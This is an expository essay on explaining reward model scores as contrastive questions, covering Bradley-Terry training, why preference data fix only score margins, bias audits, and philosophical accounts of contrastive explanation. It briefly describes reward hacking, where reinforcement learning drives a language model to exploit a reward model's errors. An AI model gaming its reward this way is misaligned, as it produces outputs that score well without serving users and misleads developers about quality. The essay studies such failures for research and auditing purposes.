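# Explaining Reward Model Judgments as Contrastive Questions

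## Reward models, comparisons and the vocabulary of facts and foils

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a language model's response and outputs a single number, which should reflect how much people would prefer that response. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and to choose between drafts, so a reward model that favors the wrong things can pass its faults on to the systems that learn from it. The number comes without a reason, so developers cannot tell from it whether a response scored well because it was accurate or because it was long.

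Researchers who explain reward models try to find the reason for a score. Most reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of responses, so it is natural to ask why one response scored higher than another. The lower-scoring response is the foil, and the answer can change when the foil changes.

### Learning from chosen and rejected responses

Developers usually build a reward model out of a language model. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design for a reward model, in which a small linear layer turns the model's internal state at the last token of the response into one number.

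Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual argument for asking annotators to choose between responses instead of grading them. An annotator may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

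Even so, people often disagree. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA asked three to five annotators to judge which response was better in most pairs, and by how much. Annotators could reject a pair if both responses were very poor, but they could not declare a tie. Their raw agreement was 0.489, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.878 after the team dropped outlying votes, pairs with widely spread votes and pairs whose average score was near zero. This left 7,118 pairs and excluded the close calls from the reward model's training data.

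To turn such choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

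The difference inside the brackets is the margin: the score of one response minus the score of another response to the same prompt. A margin of 0 gives even odds, a margin of 1 gives a 73% chance of preference, and a margin of 3 gives 95%. (Some papers use "margin" for a separate term that developers add to the training loss when annotators felt strongly about a pair. Lambert traces it to Meta's Llama 2, and Meta dropped it for Llama 3.)

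Training adjusts the model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs. If the chosen response leads by 3, the loss is about 0.05. If it trails by 3, the loss is about 3.05. Most of the pressure therefore falls on pairs that the model has the wrong way round. Adding the same number to both scores changes neither formula, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models that answer in a single pass, accordingly warns that the absolute value of a Bradley-Terry score has no probabilistic meaning of its own.

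A formula for ranking competitors does not obviously suit this job. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to justify it: each response has a fixed true value, each annotator sees that value through a personal bias and picks whichever response looks better, and the difference between the annotator's biases on the two responses follows a logistic distribution, a particular bell-shaped curve. Assuming a Gaussian distribution instead leads to a slightly different formula.

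The bigger problem is how little data there is for each response. In the public chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues use as a contrast, 130 language models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with the average model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons, so each model's score could be estimated from its own results. A response in a preference dataset, however, typically appears in one comparison, so the network has to score it using features learned from other prompts and pairs. The annotators' choices do not record which features those were.

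### How developers use the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point. As Zhao explains, the penalty keeps the language model's responses close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained on. Without it, training can narrow the language model's output to a small set of responses that exploit the reward model's errors, a failure known as reward hacking.

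Best-of-n sampling is simpler. A language model generates n responses to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. If the developer then trains the language model on the responses kept, the procedure becomes rejection sampling. Best-of-n sampling also provides foils, because the top response can be compared with the other n − 1 to explain why it scored highest.

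In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe both uses in one commercial system, the social chat characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reward model scores guided the reinforcement learning, and the team rebuilt a rejection-sampling dataset from recent user traffic with each model update. They also used reward models to compare candidate models before release. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) adds two more uses, filtering training data and steering models and agents while they run.

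### Three kinds of reward model

The scalar model described so far, which is trained on comparisons, is the most popular choice according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). *PaTaRM* (2025) points out that it learns from pairs but scores one response at a time after training. The foil therefore affects the loss during training but is absent from the input when the model scores a response.

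Other models learn from ratings along several dimensions. Annotators for the HelpSteer2 dataset graded each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and such a model learns to predict these grades by minimizing squared error. The aim is to keep information that comparisons discard. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of responses graded 1 and 5 gets the same training label as a pair graded 2 and 3 once the grades are reduced to "chosen" and "rejected".

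The reward model ArmoRM predicts ratings on 19 objectives and combines them into one score. A second network weights the objectives according to the prompt, so safety can count for a lot when a request looks dangerous and for little when it is a math problem. Because most of the objectives correlated with verbosity, the developers also subtracted a share of the verbosity rating from each. They trained the weighting network on pairs of chosen and rejected responses with a Bradley-Terry loss. ArmoRM therefore uses absolute ratings but learns their weights from comparisons.

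Ratings and comparisons do not always agree, even when the same people supply both. In the HelpSteer2 data, the gap between two responses' helpfulness grades correlated strongly (0.90) with the preference between them. But annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs with identical helpfulness grades.

The remaining kind is a judge that reads two responses at once. Nie and colleagues trained a model that takes a prompt and both responses and classifies which response is better. A developer can also give a general-purpose language model written instructions, a question and two answers, and it writes a short comparison followed by a verdict. Because the output is about the pair, there may be no separate scores to subtract, and the verdict may depend on which response came first. Nie and colleagues randomly placed the better response first or second in their training data.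 Judges can also grade a single response. The generative reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) write a critique of a response, then produce a score from the critique.

Because HelpSteer2 has ratings, comparisons and written justifications for the same responses, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could train all three kinds of reward model on matched data. They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 out of 100, and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. Starting the Bradley-Terry training from the ratings model raised the score to 93.7. The judges scored lower, at 88.1 when they wrote out a justification and 90.0 when they gave only a verdict. They had fewer than 7,000 training pairs, so this is weak evidence about judges in general. The choice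 between ratings and comparisons made little difference to accuracy, but it matters more for explanation, because a predicted grade of 4 for correctness has a meaning that an isolated Bradley-Terry score lacks.

### Facts, foils, attributions and audits

The vocabulary for contrastive questions comes from work on explanation in general. The fact is the response or outcome that somebody wants explained, and the foil is the alternative they compare it with. In an example from *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018), a user asks a moving agent why it goes up and then right (the fact) instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up (the foil). One fact can have many foils, and *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) points out that a cause that explains the fact against one foil often doesn't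 explain it against another.

Reward models fit this scheme easily, since a preference pair already contains a fact and a foil. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) takes a chosen and a rejected response, edits each, and checks whether the reward model's preference flips. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, also start with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response to the same prompt, and train a second model to describe the behaviors behind the difference.

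An attribution is a more numerical explanation. It divides a score difference among features of the input, assigning each a number of points. An audit is a systematic examination of what a reward model rewards, done to support a decision about using it.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) made the kind of measurements that can go into an audit. They tested five reward models for several biases, including length bias. For each question in a set of grade-school math questions, they prepared a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one.

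An older model, built on the DeBERTa language model, did no better than chance when the two answers were of similar length, but it usually scored the correct answer higher when that answer was padded. An auditor who saw only the padded answers would have concluded that the model could recognize correct arithmetic. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, penalized length instead and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

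### A toy reward model

Suppose a user asks a factual question and a toy reward model scores five responses. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 2 more for citing a source, but only if the answer is correct, and 1 point if the response is long. Nothing else affects the score. Response A is correct, sourced and long. The other four responses are possible foils.

| Response | Correct | Sourced | Long | Score |
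|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| B1 | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| B2 | yes | no | no | 2 |
| B3 | no | no | no | 0 |
| B4 | yes | yes | no | 4 |

A's score of 5 does little by itself to explain why A scored well, because reward models have no common scale. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) ran two reward models on about 695 RewardBench pairs each. The typical gap between the better and the worse response was 4.5 to 9.4 points for a model from the Skywork family, depending on the type of prompt, and 0.02 to 0.10 points for ArmoRM. A one-point lead would therefore be modest for the Skywork model but at least ten times the typical gap for ArmoRM.

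So the person asking must have some comparison in mind, and the table allows several. They may be comparing A with B1, which is as long and as well sourced but wrong, and asking what A gained by being correct. They may be comparing A with B2, a bare correct answer, and asking whether the sources and extra length were worth adding. If they mean B3, the question covers every difference between a full answer and a short wrong one. If they mean B4, the question is only about length, since B4 is as correct and well sourced as A.

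The question may also compare A with something other than a single response. A developer running best-of-n might want to know why A scored higher than the rest of the batch. Someone filtering training data might want to know why A cleared a cut-off of 3, which B4 also cleared and the other three responses did not.

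## What preference data fix about a score, and what they leave open

The toy reward model gave response A a score of 5. If a developer adds 100 to every score on that prompt, A scores 105 and the short wrong answer B3 scores 100, but all the margins stay the same. No comparison among the five responses could then show which version of the model is right. Annotators' choices can establish A's 5-point lead over B3, but not A's score of 5.

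### The offset proof

Let $b(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, called a prompt offset, and let $r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x)$. For any two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x, y_1) - r'(x, y_2) = r(x, y_1) + b(x) - r(x, y_2) - b(x) = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of each recorded choice depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding the same offset to both scores therefore changes neither these probabilities nor the likelihood, which is their product over the dataset. Zhao gives the same argument and concludes that preference data supervise only differences in reward.

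The argument also runs the other way. Inverting the logistic function gives

$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}.$$

If two reward models assign the same preference probability to every pair of responses to a prompt, they agree on every margin, so their scores differ by the same amount, the offset, for every response. The full set of preference probabilities for a prompt therefore determines its scores up to one constant added to all of them.

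*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt. It describes this ambiguity as well known and notes that statisticians usually have to add a constraint before they can guarantee anything about the estimated scores. Some earlier developers did this by shifting the scores to average zero on each prompt.

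The five toy responses have an average score of 2.4, so A's shifted score would be 2.6. If the developer had sampled only A and B4, the average would be 4.5 and A's shifted score would be 0.5. The constraint gives A's score a meaning, but only relative to a foil, the average response, and the score changes with the responses averaged.

### Where the offset cancels in use

In best-of-n sampling, all the candidates answer the same prompt, so an offset shifts all their scores equally and the same response wins. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on predicting a coding agent's final reward partway through a task, includes a short proof for the more general case of keeping the best k candidates, where selection likewise depends only on the order of the scores.

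Reinforcement learning takes slightly more algebra. The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point is usually a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known formula for the policy (the language model's distribution over responses) that best trades off reward against this penalty:

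$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding $b(x)$ to the scores multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, so the optimal policy does not change.

Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score. Adding an offset $b$ to every score in the group doesn't change the result, because $r_i + b - (\bar r + b) = r_i - \bar r$. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which the offset doesn't change either.

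The older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), is an exception. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that PPO trains a second network to predict the reward, and this network has to learn the general level of the scores on each prompt as well as the differences between responses. Two reward models with identical margins can therefore produce different language models. This is compatible with the result about the optimal policy, because training may never reach the optimum. The problem lies in PPO's machinery and not in reinforcement learning as such. Wu and colleagues show that the basic update underlying these algorithms can be written using margins alone:

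$$\nabla \mathcal{J} = \sum_{y_1, y_2} \big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big)\, \pi(y_2)\, \nabla \pi(y_1).$$

In this form, the update compares each response $y_1$ with every response $y_2$ that the policy might have produced, weighted by its probability.

A fixed cut-off is a simpler exception. With a cut-off of 3, the toy model keeps A and B4. If every score drops by 1.5, it keeps only A, although the margins are the same. This is why Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA recommend Bradley-Terry models only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to a prompt.

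### Which margins the comparisons fix

So far the proof has assumed that the preference probabilities are known for every pair. Real datasets cover very few pairs, so the margins they determine depend on which responses the comparisons link. These links form a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two that annotators have compared. Margins add along a path in this graph. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2, then A leads C by 3, even if nobody compared A with C. No path connects responses in separate clusters, so all the scores in one cluster can shift by the same amount without contradicting the data.

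*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores exist exactly when the log-odds of preference sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Some patterns of preference fail this condition, and no scalar score can represent them. When the condition holds, the scores are unique up to an additive constant, provided that the comparisons connect all the responses. As Sun and colleagues note, statisticians established this kind of result for tournaments in the 1950s.

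Ordinary preference data never link two prompts, because annotators compare responses to the same prompt. Each prompt therefore forms at least one separate cluster with its own constant, the prompt offset. Sun and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't require this restriction, and that annotators could compare answers to different prompts. Such comparisons would fix the offsets relative to one another and leave one constant for the whole dataset, but annotators would have to decide whether, say, a good recipe is better than a mediocre legal summary.

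Missing comparisons within a prompt are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use a new response as a foil. HelpSteer2 has two responses per prompt and one comparison between them, so a third response would have no comparison with either. Even the recorded comparison gives little information about the size of the margin $m$ between the two scores. The loss on a single recorded choice, $-\log \sigma(m)$, keeps falling as $m$ grows, so minimizing that loss alone would push the margin towards infinity.

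The network relies on features shared across prompts, which lets it extend the margins to new responses. This also keeps the margins finite, since annotators' choices on other prompts may push them in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of those features, the estimated margins approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. In practice, developers also have to stop training before the model overfits. Wang and colleagues trained their Bradley-Terry models on the data only once because further passes led to overfitting.

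Preference data determine the score margin between two responses of similar quality much more precisely than the margin between a good response and a terrible one. Raising the margin from 0 to 1 raises the implied chance of preference from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 7 to 8 changes that chance only from 99.91% to 99.97%, a difference that would take thousands of comparisons to detect.

### What partial identifiability adds

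*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) analyses how much one could learn about a reward function from unlimited data of various kinds. In its setting, an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. A trajectory is one complete run, and its return is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted.

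When people compare complete trajectories, and make the kind of random errors that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the comparisons determine the reward function except for two things. One is the reward for steps that can never occur. The other is potential shaping, which takes any function $\Phi$ of the state, with $\Phi = 0$ at the end of a run, and adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Over a run of $T$ steps the additions nearly all cancel:

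$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

*From r to Q* (2024) applies this to language models by treating each token as a step. The starting state $s_0$ is then the prompt $x$, and shaping adds the same prompt offset, $-\Phi(x)$, to the total for every response to that prompt. Skalse and colleagues also find that the potential must have the same value at every starting state, because they allow comparisons between runs that start in different states. Preference data for language models lack those comparisons, so the offset can differ from prompt to prompt.

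Shaping also moves reward between the steps of a run without affecting any comparison. If a developer wants a reward for each token, comparisons of whole responses cannot determine how to divide the total among the tokens.

Another of their theorems shows that the offset disappears if people can also compare fragments of trajectories, including an empty one that earns nothing. Their choices then fix the reward of every possible step, because the empty trajectory provides a zero point. The closest thing in HelpSteer2-Preference was the option to reject both responses, but the team left those judgments out of the data.

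The size of a margin depends on assumptions too. Skalse and colleagues show that people who never made mistakes would reveal less than people who do, because perfect choices give only an order. The Bradley-Terry model infers distances from how often people disagree, so the distances depend on the assumed form of the errors. Under the logistic assumption, preference rates of 73% and 95% correspond to margins of 1.00 and 2.94. Under a Gaussian assumption, the margins are about 0.62 and 1.64, so the second is 2.7 times the first instead of 2.9 times. Choosing the best response requires only the right order, as Sun and colleagues emphasize, but an attribution that divides a margin into points also requires the distances.

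Better data can improve the distances between scores without fixing the zero point. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) ranks comparisons by strength of preference, using signals such as annotators' response times, on the theory that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. Under reasonable assumptions, such rankings identify the scores up to a linear transformation, so any constant can still be added to all of them.

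A well-estimated margin also does not show why annotators preferred one response. Suppose they habitually favor concise answers or familiar formats without thinking much about the content. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that Bradley-Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, and that we cannot distinguish it from considered judgment using the choices without further assumptions. An explanation of the margin might therefore be right that the reward model favors conciseness, yet leave open whether the annotators would favor it on reflection.

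### The same response under two prompts

An auditor might test whether a reward model treats users differently by changing one word about the user in a prompt $x$ to get $x'$, keeping the response $y$ fixed and comparing the two scores. If $r$ fits the preference data, so does $r + b$, where the offset $b$ depends only on the prompt. Replacing $r$ with $r + b$ changes the difference $r(x, y) - r(x', y)$ by $b(x) - b(x')$. Since that can be any number, the data are compatible with a difference of either sign.

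In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on a Skywork reward model. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was described as black or white, or as female or male, and selected the pairs where this should not affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model scored each response under both versions of the prompt, and the team kept only responses whose wording did not need to change with the person's race or gender.

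On average, the same response scored 0.243 points higher under the "white" prompt than under the "black" one, and 0.236 points higher under the "male" prompt than under the "female" one. These differences alone don't establish that the reward model is biased, because a model with the differences reversed could fit the same preference data equally well. They also have no effect on GRPO, which only compares responses to the same prompt.

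The team then separated the responses by the prompt they had been written for.

| Responses written for | Gain from scoring under the "white" prompt | Gain from scoring under the "male" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| the white or male version | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| the black or female version | 0.153 | 0.088 |
| Difference | 0.178 | 0.291 |

The last row is a difference of differences, and no prompt offset can affect it. For a response $y$ written for prompt $x$ and a response $y'$ written for prompt $x'$,

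$$[r(x, y) - r(x', y)] - [r(x, y') - r(x', y')] = [r(x, y) - r(x, y')] - [r(x', y) - r(x', y')].$$

The right-hand side contains two ordinary margins for $y$ over $y'$, one under each prompt. Offsets cancel inside each margin. Demir and colleagues report half the difference, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, as the bonus for a response under the prompt it was written for. This part does affect GRPO, because it changes which responses to a prompt score best. It rewards the language model for answering the two prompts differently even though the correct answer is the same.

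Their training experiments fit this account. Before reinforcement learning, responses written for the two groups, with words such as "he" and "she" swapped, received nearly the same scores under the same prompt. After ordinary GRPO, their scores had diverged. The team tried several remedies, including one that equalized average scores across the two prompts and another that first rescored both sets of responses under a shared prompt, so that the offset cancelled. The language models used as judges rated the second remedy's answers highest for equal treatment. None of the remedies fully prevented bias from growing during training.

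The 0.24-point shift could do harm if a developer used this reward model to filter training data with one cut-off for all prompts, because the same answer would pass more often when the prompt described a white or male person. An audit of that filter should report the raw shift, while an audit of GRPO training should report the difference of differences.

### Any response can be the foil

Skalse and colleagues regard an ambiguity as harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. The question "Why did A score 4 points more than B1?" passes this test because adding a prompt offset to both scores leaves the difference unchanged, but "Why did A score 5?" fails because the offset changes A's score. Comparison data alone do not make an isolated score meaningful, so an explanation that accounts for all 5 points must rely on a zero point from some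 other source.

Foils from outside the training data are also legitimate. If the data and the network's features determine the margins on a prompt, they determine all of them, and the margins are consistent with each other. For example, if A leads B1 by 4 and B2 leads B1 by 1, then A leads B2 by 3. The offset proof applies equally to responses that annotators saw and to new ones that an auditor writes. A new response that is far from anything in the training data still has a margin, but that margin is a less reliable guide to what people would prefer.

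The proof therefore shows only that an explanation of a Bradley-Terry score needs a foil or some other reference point. The person asking chooses which one to use.

### Models trained on ratings

Reward models that learn from ratings are the strongest objection, since the offset proof doesn't apply to them. Suppose annotators rated a response 4 for helpfulness and the model predicts 4, so the squared error is 0. Adding 1 to every score raises the error to 1, so training corrects the offset. Wang and colleagues found that their ratings model's scores typically stayed within the annotators' scale of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. They consider such a model suitable for filtering by an absolute cut-off.

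Their best Bradley-Terry model gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.50 to 2.65. A response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one in its pair. This model started out as the ratings model, but lost the 0-to-4 scale during later training on comparisons. The team also exaggerated the effect of that training by extrapolating the model's weights, which may account for some of the spread. A developer who wants anchored scores can't get them just by starting from an anchored model.

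For models that still predict ratings, the objection largely succeeds. "Why did this response get a 4 for correctness?" can be answered without mentioning another response, because the annotators' instructions define a 4. But the answer is no more precise than the scale, so it cannot explain why annotators preferred one response to another with the same grade. ArmoRM is a mixed case, since its ratings are anchored but the weights that combine them come from comparisons.

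Whatever the data leave open, a finished network outputs one definite number, and an engineer can trace how the network computed it. This second version of the objection applies to every reward model, but much of what fixes the offset has nothing to do with preferences. Suppose the last layer adds a constant to every score. That constant cancels in every margin, so it doesn't affect the Bradley-Terry loss, and it stays near its initial value unless some other part of the training procedure moves it. An explanation of A's score that included this constant would describe the network accurately, but the constant doesn't reflect anything people like in A.

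Other parts of the offset are less arbitrary. The Skywork model scored the same response higher under the white or male prompt in about 70% of comparisons, which is too regular to be an accident of initialization. Features the network learned for ranking responses probably also react to the prompt. Tracing that reaction would be useful to developers who use PPO or a fixed cut-off, where the offset can change the outcome. It would explain why this network gives higher scores for some prompts, but another network trained on the same comparisons could have the same margins and a different offset.

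## Philosophical accounts of "why this rather than that"

An engineer who traces how a network computed A's score of 5 seems to explain the score without mentioning a second response. Some philosophers, called contrastivists, would reply that the explanation still has an unstated foil, because every explanation has a foil. Their opponents think that "Why A rather than B?" can be restated as an ordinary question with no foil. The offset proof can't settle the dispute, because it concerns what preference data determine, not what an explanation is.

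### Typewriters, bank robbers and apples

Fred Dretske drew philosophers' attention to contrastive statements in 1972. One of his later examples is "Clyde sold his typewriter to Alex". Stressing "sold" contrasts the sale with a gift or a loan, while stressing "Alex" contrasts Alex with other possible buyers. The event is the same either way, but "Clyde needed the money" explains why he sold the typewriter instead of giving it away, not why he sold it to Alex.

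Alan Garfinkel made a similar point with a story about the bank robber Willie Sutton. In Garfinkel's version, a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied that banks were where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the priest wanted to know why he was a robber at all. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) quotes Garfinkel's conclusion that we explain a state of affairs "together with a definite space of alternatives to it".

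Bas van Fraassen turned the idea into a theory of why-questions in 1980. On his account, a why-question has a topic (the fact to be explained), a contrast class (the topic and its alternatives) and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of factor can count as an answer. The person asking assumes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) discusses van Fraassen's example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The answer "Because he was hungry" may explain why Adam ate the apple instead of throwing it away, but not why he chose it over the other fruit.

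Suppose a developer asks why A beat the other four toy responses in a best-of-five round. The topic is that A scored highest, and the alternatives are that one of the others did. The relevance relation depends on what the developer wants to know. Someone choosing training data may want an explanation that cites an attribute of the response, such as its correctness, while someone debugging the network may want one that cites a step in its computation.

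### Limits on answers and on foils

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation, so almost any truth could explain any other if we chose a suitable relation. For example, someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, take other dates as the contrast class and choose astrological influence as the relevance relation. The positions of the planets at Kennedy's birth would then count as an answer.

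An obvious remedy is to require a causal connection. Miller describes Germund Hesslow's test for what explains why one object has a property that the objects in a comparison group lack. A factor passes if the first object would have lacked the property without it and the others would have had the property with it. A dropped cigarette explains why one barn burned down and others didn't, because it would have set fire to the others too. Oxygen doesn't, because the other barns had oxygen and did not burn.

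The same test works on the toy reward model. A scored 5, while B4, which is equally correct and well sourced but short, scored 4. Length passes the test because a long B4 would have scored 5 and a short A would not. Correctness fails because B4 is already correct. A's file name also fails because renaming the file would change neither score. Reward models are unusually well suited to this test because we can edit a response and run the model again, which we can't do with a past event like the barn fire.

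Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, points out that foils also need limits, since otherwise we could ask why 2 + 2 = 4 rather than London being in Asia. He requires that someone could reasonably have expected the foil in the same circumstances. For example, Copernicus's critics asked why the stars looked fixed rather than shifting, because a moving Earth should have made them appear to shift. By this standard, we need to explain why a reward model scored a wrong answer above a correct one, because many people would have expected the opposite. In most contexts, we don't need to explain why it scored a correct answer above a string of random letters.

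### Lipton's Difference Condition

Under Peter Lipton's Difference Condition, to explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. Lipton defends the condition in *Making a Difference* by asking why Smith, rather than Jones, contracted paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones didn't have syphilis, but not if Jones had it too, even though it caused Smith's paresis.

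Smith and Jones could both have had paresis, so the fact and the foil are compatible. The scores of two responses are also compatible, since A can score 5 whatever B4 scores. But only one response can come first in a best-of-n round (ties aside), so in that case the fact and the foil are incompatible.

Lipton uses compatible contrasts against two rival theories. He takes Dennis Temple's work to suggest that we explain P and then note that P ruled out Q, but Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from falling ill too. David Lewis proposed that we cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. For example, he explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford by saying that Monash had invited him. Lipton replies that if Oxford had also invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no longer explain the choice. In the toy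 model, A's correctness contributes to A's score and could never contribute to B4's. It would therefore meet Lewis's condition for explaining why A beat B4, but Lipton's condition excludes it because B4 is also correct.

Lipton argues that naming a foil helps because "Why P?" is often a question about what would have been different earlier if P had not happened, and this usually has no definite answer. If there had been no famine in India one year, that might have been because the rains came or because the government had stored more food. If we ask why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought did not, we hold fixed the drought and everything else the countries have in common, including similarities we don't know about, and look for a difference such as food reserves.

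A could have failed to score 5 because it was wrong, because the network had different weights, or because the prompt offset was lower. Using B1 as the foil, which is wrong but just as long and well sourced, holds the network, prompt, offset, sources and length constant, so only correctness differs. Real responses rarely match this closely. Two freely written answers may differ in nearly every sentence, and a foil then holds much less constant.

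Lipton's account also suggests that a full trace of the network would not show which parts of the computation explain a difference in scores. In his example, a car is belching black smoke and God gives the owner a complete derivation of the smoke from the laws of nature. Many of the causes in the derivation also make the car run normally, so removing one might only stop the engine. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, most of the computation behind A's score also takes place when the network scores a bad response, so an engineer who wants to correct a fault needs to know which parts differ.

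Lipton acknowledges that real cases usually involve several differences, some of which may work against each other, but he leaves open how the Difference Condition should handle them. This matters for reward models. A's 5-point lead over B3 comes from correctness, sources and length, and 2 of those points require both correctness and sources. We can use the condition to list the three differences, but not to divide the points among them. Attribution methods need an additional rule for that, such as Shapley values, with a reference input as the foil.

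### Contrasts among causes

Saying that A scored well because it was long leaves open what length it is being compared with. Adding 50 words to a short answer may raise its score, while adding 500 may lower it.

Several philosophers have argued that causes, like effects, need foils. Jonathan Schaffer analyzes causation as a relation among four things, in which C rather than C* causes E rather than E*. James Woodward represents causes and effects as variables, so explaining a green flame means explaining why the variable "color" took the value green rather than another. Hitchcock, in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*, notes that philosophers had studied emphasis in causal claims and in why-questions almost separately, and gives a single probabilistic account of both.

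Gijsbers uses double contrasts to explain why irrelevant details spoil some explanations. Saying that a sample of salt dissolved because it was hexed salt wrongly suggests that ordinary salt would not have dissolved. But if a sorcerer's apprentice mistakenly picked up hexed salt instead of silicon dioxide, "because it is hexed salt" is a good answer, since the relevant alternative is silicon dioxide, which doesn't dissolve.

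Explanations of reward models can mislead in the same way, even when they describe the winning response accurately. "A won because it was correct and polite" suggests that a rude version of A would have scored lower, but politeness has no effect on the score in the toy model.

### Does "rather than" add anything?

Temple argued in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" just means "Why P and not Q?" If P and Q cannot both happen, P implies that Q did not. As Shan points out in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation*, "P and not Q" is then logically equivalent to P, so on Temple's reading the contrastive question becomes "Why P?"

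In Lipton's counterexample, his preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it doesn't explain why he went to the theatre. John Carroll replied that the preference explains both. Gijsbers finds this implausible, because someone could hate contemporary plays but hate older ones more. That preference would explain the choice between the two plays but not the decision to see one. Gijsbers thinks the difference arises because, in answering the contrastive question, we can take for granted that Lipton went to one of the two.

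Best-of-n sampling produces many cases of this kind. If every candidate is poor, one may win because it has two errors and the others have three. That explains why it beat them, but it would be a strange explanation of why the response was good.

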